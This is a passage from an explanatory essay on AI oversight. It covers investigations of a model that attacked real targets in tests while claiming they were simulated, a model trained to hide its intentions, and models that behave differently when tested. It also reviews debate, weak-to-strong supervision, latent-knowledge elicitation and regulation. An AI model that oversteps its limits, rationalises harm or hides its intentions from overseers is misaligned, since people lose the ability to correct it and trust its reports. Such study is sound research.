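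The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with the same model, Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied its behaviour for the institute in simulated replications, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that these invalid reasons could make monitoring harder, because an overseer who believes them will mistake misconduct for confusion. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour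 as evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had less evidence to work with. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The search doesn't prove that nobody looked inside the model, but reports of that length would probably have mentioned it.

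Access to the model matters because anyone with the weights can feed a transcript back through it and recompute the activations, even if nobody stored them at the time of the incident. Without the model, investigators can't do this or rerun the incident as Anthropic did, so they have only the transcripts, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. Even with access, investigators might have learned little, since current interpretability tools struggle with long tasks in complicated environments.

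As the gap widens, an investigator may be able to say exactly what happened and have only the model's own account of why.

### Correcting the cause of a fault

Developers can correct a fault more precisely if they know what produced it. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for nerdiness, and Anthropic used descriptions of activations to find the training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. In both cases, the developers only needed to know which part of the training to change.

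Anthropic examined its reinforcement learning environments and training runs but found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. The problem has nevertheless decreased in its later models. When Anthropic reran the incidents with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, those models misbehaved less and backed down more often. The company has also added three tests to its pre-release checks, including a challenge that a model can complete only by harming a simulated "real" internet.

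A developer can make a fault rarer without knowing its cause, by changing the training and testing again. Suppose a model repeats a harmful act in 10% of reruns, and after retraining it doesn't do so in 50 reruns. If the rate were still 10%, the chance of this would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the retraining could have removed the tendency, or it could have taught the model to recognise this situation and avoid the act only there. Developers can test new situations to tell these apart, although they have to think of the right ones. Training against whatever a monitor flags is riskier still. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, penalising "bad thoughts" taught a model to hide its intentions.

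Patches of this kind might also interact unexpectedly. A developer who doesn't know why either of two patches works can only learn what they do together by testing them.

### When models help to build their successors

AI systems are doing more and more of the work of developing AI. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a figure that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin cites in a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic warns in the filing for its share offering that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to thezvi's *AI #193*.

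If a model with an undetected flaw writes training data or designs tests for its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw, and the tests may miss it. People would have to understand both the new model and what the old one contributed to it, in less time. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and training without people taking part.

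Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that raises the frontier of performance. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable, but it may use it for safety and security research if it judges internal use safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the model. Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days for large advances, which a regulator could extend.

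Some problems have taken much longer than fourteen days to find. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. Even a 90-day wait would have ended months before that. A waiting period gives people time to understand a model, but it works only if their methods can find the important problems in that time.

Anthropic also assesses how significant algorithmic advances affect safety and monitorability before it uses them in training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This may help oversight more than the wait does, because a developer can reject a design that would make its models harder to monitor, though it would have to accept the lost performance.

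### Debate

Oversight becomes harder when the supervisor can't judge whether the work is good. A person can check a model's summary of a short letter, but not its review of a million lines of code. Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a method of oversight in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which one won. Training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy would be to tell the truth.

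Suppose one debater claims that a million-step calculation is correct, and the other says it contains an error. The judge can't check a million steps, so the second debater says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check. In theory, perfect debaters could help a judge with limited computing time correctly answer a much larger class of problems than the judge could by checking a single answer and its supporting argument.

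The 2018 paper tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It got 59.4% of the digits right when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In 2024, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

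In that experiment the judges lacked information, and the debaters could quote relevant passages to them. A supervisor of a more capable model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in 2024, using weaker models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked information, but the results were mixed when it lacked only ability.

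A dishonest debater can also build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other states how likely each one is to be true, which lets it cast doubt on the whole without locating the exact error. Their proof that an honest debater can win requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

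Debate tests whether a model's answer is right, not how the model reached it. It could help people judge a model's code or its explanation of a circuit without helping them understand the model any better.

### Training a strong model under weak supervision

A teacher can sometimes train a student who ends up better than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether the same is true of AI. The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor to label training examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. If the strong model only imitated its supervisor, it would learn the mistakes too. But it may already have learned the right concept in its earlier training, and then even bad labels can be enough to get it to apply that concept.

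They measured success by how much of the difference in performance the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. In an invented example, if the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 67%, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks after the researchers added a training term that reinforced its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

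AI systems are now working on this problem too. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its agents beat human researchers in experiments on this kind of training. Those experiments have correct answers to score against, though, which people supervising a superhuman model won't have. A strong model may also learn to predict what its supervisor will say, mistakes included. On every example the supervisor labels correctly, such a model looks the same as one that has learned the task itself, so a developer who can't look inside has trouble telling which one it has trained.

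### Eliciting what a model knows but does not say

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a related problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. Someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI system has predicted the theft and represents it internally, but everything looks fine to the people watching.

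Developers would like to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state. They can give it examples only from cases they understand. A reporter that translates the internal state accurately would get those examples right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when the camera misleads people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. The report examines training methods meant to reliably produce the accurate reporter, but none of them works in the worst case.

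Researchers have made progress on easier versions of this problem. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still find the right answers in the models' activations. The probes closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings on a measure of how well they separated true statements from false ones. They closed 75% on questions harder than those used to train them. The drop matters because anyone overseeing a very capable model could only train probes on questions easy enough for people to answer.

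This problem arose in practice in the Mythos 5 investigation. Separate copies recognised most of the evidence as real, while the copy pursuing the goal wrote that the evidence was simulated. A reliable reporter could reveal what that copy had represented. Activation verbalisers are an attempt to build such a reporter, but they can make the mistake described in the 2021 report by describing what a reader would guess from the text rather than what the model represents.

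Of all these proposals, eliciting latent knowledge depends most directly on a model's internals. Debate and weak supervision can work through outputs alone, but their success depends on how much stronger the model is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated this effect using games between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. It rated both sides on the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games, and it did worse against still stronger models. Games are a rough guide to real oversight, but these success rates are a poor basis for relying on oversight alone.

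### Do developers need to understand a model before they build a stronger one?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems central to the economy and national security would have so much autonomy that it was "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety training and adversarial testing work on behaviour, and aren't robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Both arguments are about deception more than ordinary mistakes. Doctors prescribe some medicines they don't fully understand because trials show they are effective, but a model, unlike a medicine, could recognise a test and behave differently in it.

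Nanda treats interpretability as one safeguard among several and doubts that it can provide the assurance this view calls for. If he is right, requiring full understanding before further progress would in effect stop progress. A partial explanation could also make developers too confident, a risk Barez and colleagues discuss in their survey.

OpenAI's practice is closest to the view that behavioural evidence with layered safeguards is enough. The company combines tests, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial audits. It plans to make those audits a core part of its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to use. The case for this approach is that it uses methods that exist now and improves them whenever they fail. OpenAI says these methods could miss rare faults, or could fail because a model detects that it is being tested. Several of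 the layers also share a weakness because they depend on models to review what other models write.

A third view is that development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. He doesn't make understanding a condition for continuing development, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

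Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could noticeably weaken a company's competitive position, but it gives interpretability research very little extra time. In 2025, Amodei thought a lead of one or two years over China could determine whether a working "brain scan" of AI models arrived in time.

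thezvi thinks Amodei's plan falls well short. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that it assumes companies can make AI acceptably safe through excellent operations and a moderate amount of caution. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he doesn't expect this to be enough for superintelligence. Christiano, too, expects that people will no longer understand how systems think once they become superhuman. In a November lecture that Henry describes, he asked for visibility into AI companies, because most of the evidence anyone would need to forecast the next few months is secret.

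Slowing down is the most sensible of these responses to a widening gap, provided that developers use the time to work on methods for finding problems. Waiting for a complete explanation could take forever, and behavioural evidence gets weaker as the stakes rise. But one company slowing down alone can't gain much time for everyone.

### What companies and governments have committed to

In 2025 Anthropic set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but it hasn't reached that point. Its activation monitors aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence, and it couldn't find the root cause of biased reasoning in its own models. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if "by 2027" means the start of that year. If it means the end, a year remains, but the team has moved away from the full explanations that Amodei had in mind.

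The target is also hard to test, because measuring what share of a model's problems a method detects requires knowing how many problems there are. Researchers can count only the problems they plant. In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent missed many of the planted problems even with the best tool.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing serious risks, calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe but does not specify what that argument must contain. It also requires risk reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the roadmap's items are "public goals" that the company can change, and that nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release. Missing an interpretability goal would therefore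 not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model, though senior leaders and the board can veto big advances in capability at certain points.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law lets developers choose their own assessment methods.

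The European Union's AI Act requires more. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions about them. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, but not the model's internal computation. A developer could comply with either law without being able to explain how its model works internally.

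In 2025, Amodei argued against legally requiring brain scans of AI models, because the methods were so new that nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. His November 2026 proposals go much further and would require risk assessments before training and internal use, outside audits, and independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Regulators could block a model that poses unacceptable risks. As Mynavi News summarises them, the proposals still don't require anyone to explain a model's internals, though an evaluator with that much access could ask to see what the developer has found about them.
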